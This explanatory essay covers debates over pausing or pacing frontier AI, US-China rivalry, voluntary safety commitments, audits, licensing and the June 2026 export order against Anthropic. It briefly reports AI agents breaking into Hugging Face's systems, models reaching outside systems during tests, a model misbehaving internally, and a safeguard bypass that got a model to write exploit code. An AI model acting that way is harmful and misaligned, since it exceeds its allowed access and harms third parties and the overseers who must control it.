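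The group's essay *AI 2040* describes the deal it hopes for, in which, according to Semafor's *View*, the two countries would pause frontier research for a couple of years while they build the safeguards that later work would need. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by making companies more open about their work and spreading power among more companies and countries. Semafor's reviewer liked the economic optimism but thought the plan read like a fairy tale, because it needed world leaders to put aside politics and greed.

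Others want a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban has no end date, so nobody can wait for it to expire.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

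The list of traits is meant to let the government act before anyone has built superintelligence. It is also the hardest part of the bill to write, because a trait that sounds like an early form of superintelligence may already exist in a useful product. In November, the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That month Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would also need a careful definition. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, and that the danger lies towards the other extreme, where models build their successors without human involvement.

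### Washington and Beijing respond

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within a day. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he also told a Los Angeles conference by phone that the danger was "a hoax".

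Other Republicans were less dismissive of the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some safety measures but opposed a moratorium because he thought China would get ahead. He wanted industry leaders to meet and work out a solution, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but not to pretend they needed anyone's permission.

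China's first public reaction was also hostile. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had made this reaction more likely by treating a large lead over authoritarian countries as part of his plan, because it is difficult to ask a rival to slow down for everyone's safety while promising to keep it behind.

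The two governments have since talked about AI more than these reactions suggested they would. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and the Chinese government said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Neither government announced a slowdown, but the incident channel could help each learn whether the other was having the same problems.

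### Would rivals simply continue?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The rule is understandable, but if every company had one, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

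A law that applied to every American company would deal with this problem but not with foreign competition. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would not keep up its present speed if American development slowed. Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones by release date, partly because their developers learn from American models as they appear. They train on the models' outputs, a practice called *distillation*, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

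The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies seem to make up about half of that by distilling American models. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on the research itself would shrink the American lead, but according to ChinaTalk they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

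These estimates rest on a few experiments with distillation. They could also change quickly. Anthropic says early results show that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences keep working, Chinese developers will be further behind, but an American slowdown will slow them less.

The answer therefore depends on the length of the pause. A wait of 60 or 90 days fits easily within a seven-month lead. The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, and accepts that this would probably need China's agreement.

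### Checking a pause from outside

Outsiders can't easily confirm the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that only Anthropic knew the original November date, only Anthropic will know when pretraining begins, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a document it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. Because a false statement in that filing could have legal consequences, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. But investors cannot use the filing to check what the company does in January.

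The 14-day wait has a similar weakness because Anthropic decides which research counts as improving capabilities. Safety work is exempt, but many projects improve both safety and capabilities. For example, teaching a model to find its own mistakes may make it more reliable and more capable.

A waiting period written into law could be easier to check. annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version of a model, like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of security flaws. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for example to stop another model already causing damage.

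The hash would prove that a particular version of the model existed by a certain date without revealing how it worked. It would not show what employees had done with the model since, so the auditor would also need access to the company's records of use, perhaps through an embedded evaluator. Someone would have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can really measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

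Verifying an agreement with China would be even harder, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' research records. A pause on very large training runs might be easier to monitor because such runs need big data centres. But as AI does more of the research, a ban on large runs would miss more of the progress, as Anthropic's delay does.

### Who gains from a slower race

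Sacks accused Amodei of *regulatory capture*, meaning that an established company helps write rules that protect it from newcomers. There is some reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Anthropic's shares also rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very expensive, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the essay.

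Trump made nearly the opposite charge. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them, and took this as a reason to doubt them. Strong rules could hardly have both effects on the same company, and which was more likely would depend on the details.

A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would mostly restrict the leaders, and competitors with weaker models could use the time to catch up. Compulsory audits and risk assessments would favour large companies more than a waiting period would, because start-ups have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare. Legislators could limit this effect by exempting models well below the frontier. Nadella, whose company builds its own models and also sells models from other companies, supported Amodei's proposals but wanted to be sure that a handful of organisations did not end up controlling AI.

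Sacks also argued, as a criticism, that companies have a selfish reason to slow down, since they could face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, this suggests that liability law can make developers more careful even without rules on the pace of development.

### The price of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei cites this to explain why he does not want AI development to stop. His concern is the most serious objection to any long delay. If AI helps researchers find cures sooner, a one-year pause will delay those cures, and people they would have saved that year will die.

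Supporters of a slowdown reply that today's models would remain in use. 80,000 Hours argues that these models could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to apply them. A pause would therefore give up fewer benefits, though some discoveries probably do need better models.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the decision to that of a patient with heart disease considering surgery. The operation could kill the patient immediately or add many years of life. Each month without surgery carries a smaller risk, but those risks add up. Waiting may be wise if a better surgeon will soon be available.

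Suppose, for illustration, that surgery today carries a 10% risk of death, so 90% of patients survive. If 1% of patients die during a month's wait, but the surgical risk falls to 8% by the end of it, about 91% survive (0.99 × 0.92), so waiting is slightly better. If the surgical risk falls only to 9.5%, about 89.6% survive, so operating today is better. Waiting is worthwhile only if surgery becomes safer fast enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay, and nobody knows the equivalent numbers for AI.

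In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, separate preparing to slow AI development from actually slowing it. They take the possible benefits of faster AI seriously, and want the government to start now on measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. They think that with good preparation, AI might even advance faster and spread more widely than it does today while developers manage the risks of automated research.

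### Using the time

Extra time does little good if nobody has planned how to use it, as Amodei argued about 2023. Anthropic's plan for its six weeks is fairly specific, but most of the work it describes is for Anthropic's own engineers. The six weeks also come at a bad time for American legislators, at the very end of a session of Congress.

The recombinant DNA debate offers a better example of a pause that let outsiders deliberate. In July 1976, after the new federal rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on some of the riskier experiments. It then appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel heard from scientists on both sides for several months and in January 1977 recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards. The council made those safeguards law the next month.

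The panel was deciding about a few laboratories in one city, which is much easier than deciding how fast the world should develop AI. But its members had no special training in the subject and took only about six months to reach a decision the council could use. They had a definite question, experts who had to explain themselves, and an assurance that the experiments would not begin before they had finished.

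## Whether AI developers should make these decisions alone

AI developers usually make these decisions alone, whereas Harvard and MIT did not decide alone whether the experiments in Cambridge could go ahead. Developers choose when to train a model, which tests it has to pass, who gets it first (Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, for example) and when everyone else gets it. Governments seldom intervene, though the American government did so abruptly in June 2026.

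### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records and the results of failed tests, and their engineers have often worked with a model for months before an outside tester sees it. They can also act within days. When OpenAI's model for long-running tasks misbehaved inside the company, staff paused access and wrote new tests. A legislature might not have begun discussing the problem in that time.

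AI developers are also held accountable for some of the harm they cause. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and others over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Officials, by contrast, rarely face consequences for approving a bad model or blocking a good one.

Governments may also be less careful than companies. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, although no law required it to. Five months later, President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Someone who wants caution could reasonably prefer to let the company decide whether to release a model.

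These are good reasons for developers to take part in every important decision and to act first in an emergency, but not for giving them the final say. A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent.

### Conflict of interest

Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley saw a developer's conflict of interest firsthand as members of OpenAI's board. The directors of a nonprofit controlled the business, and their duty was to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023, Toner, McCauley and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

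*AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, a 2024 essay in The Economist, concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. It praised private efforts to develop AI responsibly but argued that nobody could enforce them without outside oversight. It also warned that badly designed regulation could burden small companies, and called for governments to write the rules independently of the largest companies.

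Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine that an outside law firm's review had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore a poor example of a board trying to stop a dangerous model. But it shows that directors with full legal power over a chief executive could not use it once the staff and investors, who had a great deal of money at stake, took his side.

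A company with a conflict of interest can still make a sound decision. Anthropic, for example, gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company weighed the risks carefully or chose what suited its business, and caution costs a company more as its rivals catch up.

### Missing knowledge

Developers also know little about most of the places where people use their models. OpenAI's engineers could not have told a history teacher which essay assignments would stop being useful evidence of a pupil's ability.

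The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and is scattered among people who never report it to any central office. He was arguing against central planning, and his point counts against a government ministry as much as against a company.

The objection that developers lack relevant knowledge is the easiest for them to meet. They can hire nurses and teachers, pay for trials, and give professionals early access. Missing knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult people and give them time, but a weaker reason to let anyone else block a release.

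### Legitimacy

Even a company that had no conflict of interest and knew everything relevant might have no right to decide how much risk strangers should bear. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies the power of technology companies, asks what power is used for, how it is used and who holds it. Good results are an answer only to the first question. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all, a decision that companies have so far made for themselves.

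The simplest version of the argument, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is too broad. The political theorist Robert Goodin found that this principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice deeply affects all four, yet nobody thinks they should vote on whom she marries.

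A better version of the argument concerns the risk of serious harm to people who have not agreed to it. Unlike a rejected suitor, a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack loses something he had a right to. Customers choose to use a product, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any such risk when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. On this view, a company can change a chatbot's tone without asking the public, but it needs some public authority to create dangers it cannot confine to its customers.

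The principle is awkward for governments too. People in other countries face many of the same risks as Americans, but only Americans can vote for the officials who oversee most frontier developers.

### Promises from Seoul to the White House

Companies have often answered these objections with public promises, such as the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reported that nobody had created a way to monitor those commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect their models' parameters from theft. The scores relied on public information, so a company with good security could still have scored zero, but the public had no way to know whether its security was good.

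In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by early 2025 explaining how it would measure severe risks and which ones it would consider "intolerable". They also promised that, in the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said governments would have to add regulation.

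By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that two of the eight had done something: IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Two of the other six, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

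The twelve companies that did publish frameworks often gave themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these frameworks, and the median was about 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%. Many of the commitments were so vague that the researchers found it difficult to determine whether a company had kept them.

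AI developers' promises to stop have fared worst. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The same companies had also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

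The Institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not neutral. But seven outside experts did the grading, and they gave no company more than a C+. Some of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, reported in a survey that they had carried out most of what their frameworks described.

A company that pledged to stop can fairly argue that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. That may justify changing the pledge. But people who relied on it, including governments that held off regulating, had no say in the change.

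The latest promises date from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* recounts. Each company agreed to four measures:

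- internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
- a team to make sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems.

Trump called the AI accord signed by top tech firms "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord contained no penalties and did not specify who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Many developers already had internal safety teams.

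The accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

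Still, the accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect, because each company has agreed to let an outsider check its work. So far, companies have mostly kept promises to publish a document but have weakened the promise that might have made them lose their lead. Agreeing to an audit could be either kind of promise, depending on what a company must do when the auditor finds a serious fault.

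### What policy and ethics experts add

A company that promises to avoid "intolerable" risks has to decide which risks count as intolerable. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but that estimate does not determine what likelihood is acceptable.

Everyday safeguards raise the same problem. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked one known way around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more legitimate programming work. Anthropic could measure both effects, but it also had to decide how much inconvenience to honest users was acceptable for each attack blocked.

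Policy experts can explain how similar rules have worked in other industries and how companies got around them. Ethicists can point out who a choice leaves worse off, and whether people disagree about the facts or about what matters. Engineers meeting on their own can easily miss these things, especially when the people left worse off are not customers.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on what is morally right. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people who reason carefully about ethics and have time to gather the facts are more likely to reach a sound conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman later gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. This is some evidence against moral expertise, but the experiment tested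 quick reactions to short scenarios, whereas advising on a policy may take months.

Outsiders also have trouble identifying a moral expert. Biosecurity specialists can compare their forecasts with a laboratory trial, and mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, but there is no similar test for a judgement about acceptable risk. Estlund's question also applies to ethicists, because even being right would not give them authority over other people. Ethicists are therefore more useful for clarifying a choice than for making it.

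Another worry is who pays the experts. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. It found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. It may have more influence on which questions researchers choose to study, and that would be harder to detect.

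Google's ethics council shows how little power a company's advisers can have. On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. They could only advise Google. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, decided not to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

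The council gave no advice, so we cannot tell from its failure whether its advice would have been good. Google had chosen the members itself, and when staff asked why James was included, it could not point to a fair selection procedure. Removing her would not have solved this, because a council that suited Google's employees would not have represented the public either. Google was also able to dissolve the council in nine days, so the council had little power over the company.

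The mathematicians who advise OpenAI avoided part of this problem by setting up their own group, but the company can still ignore them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Governments have conflicts of interest too, which weakens the argument that companies' conflicts justify government control. The American government's order against Anthropic is a useful test because officials acted quickly and with real power.

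On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, under which developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after working with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

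The government did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained copies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

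The reasons for the order are less clear. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns such users in a defined set of countries, while his order covered foreigners from every country.

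Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere nearly everything the order kept from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it reported that government testers also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

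Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's account of the order to a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

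The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

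The government's motives were open to doubt, just as a company's are. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected officials were targeting the company. The public evidence does not prove this. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol that month at the administration's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But because the government acted by private letter, outsiders could not judge its reasons.

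Officials may also have known too little. If Anthropic's account is correct, they acted on evidence that other models would also have produced, and they could have found this out by running the same task on a few of them.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks the public should face. But its authority depends on the law, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over this question on 23 June. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules for everyone.

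The order has some merit. Officials acted three days after the release, and Anthropic fixed the reported weakness. If the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared, a long public process would have been worse. Such an emergency power is defensible if officials must soon publish their reasons and a court or another agency can promptly review them. Anthropic argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

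The administration's next step was not much more open. On 4 August it showed AI companies a draft framework for reviewing models before release but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, a coalition of groups argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

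These reviews are officially voluntary, but a company that might receive a letter like Anthropic's is not entirely free to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order.

### Disclosure, audits and licences

The main ways for developers and governments to share authority differ in who makes the final decision and which objections to developers' control they address.

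| Arrangement | Final decision | What it improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides and discloses | Developer | Outsiders know more and can criticise or sue | Nobody can stop a release |
| Independent audit | Developer, unless a law gives the findings force | Someone else checks the company's account | The company may choose the auditor and the standards |
| Licensing | Government agency | Someone without a commercial stake can refuse | Officials can be slow, badly informed or partisan |
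| Citizens' assembly | Usually a legislature or the voters | People who would bear the risk have a say | It takes months, and politicians can ignore it |

Disclosure is the easiest to introduce, and some American states already require it. According to the Future of Life Institute, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. But the definitions of an incident are narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer counts only in some circumstances. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not have qualified.

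Audits go further because someone other than the company examines the evidence. But it is hard to keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them. Accountants had the same problem. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the firms. California has begun to do something similar for AI, with laws that create a process for validating auditors, and Illinois has made safety audits compulsory, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House accord has neither protection.

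Licensing is the only one of these arrangements that lets a public body refuse permission before any harm occurs. For 18 days, Anthropic in effect needed a licence, but the order contained few of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable. A licensing law could set out what a developer must show, how long the agency has to answer and where the developer can appeal. A law with these terms would suit people who distrust both officials and companies, because it would restrain both.

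These arrangements also work best together. Auditors would let a licensing agency check what a company tells it, and the agency could require the company to act on the auditors' findings. Developers would still need to be free to shut down a dangerous model without waiting for permission.

### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

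These answers do not show whom Americans would trust to set the pace of AI. Gallup asked a related question in 2025, and 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests, far more than chose the government or the companies. That result is a year older and concerns who should test AI, not who should decide what happens next. But it suggests that many people distrust both companies and officials, so people who favour slower AI do not necessarily want the government to control it.

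Polls also record what people think before they have had to consider the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may not have thought about the medical treatments that slower development could delay, or about how much slower it should be.

A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what people think after they have studied a subject. Organisers select members partly by lottery, so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a much more liberal law. This required a change to the constitution, which voters approved by about two to one in May 2018.

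About 18 months passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time, so an assembly would be a poor way to decide whether to release a particular model. It would be better suited to longer-lasting questions, such as whether AI systems should be allowed to design their successors without human involvement.

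The public's influence also depends on who organises an assembly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle, on respecting disabled people's rights, to those it used for Claude 3. The public had some influence, but Anthropic chose the question and decided how much of the public's input to use.

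The Trump administration has chosen to consult instead. Its AI task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, after talking to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The report is due around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' deadline to have minimum internal standards in place.
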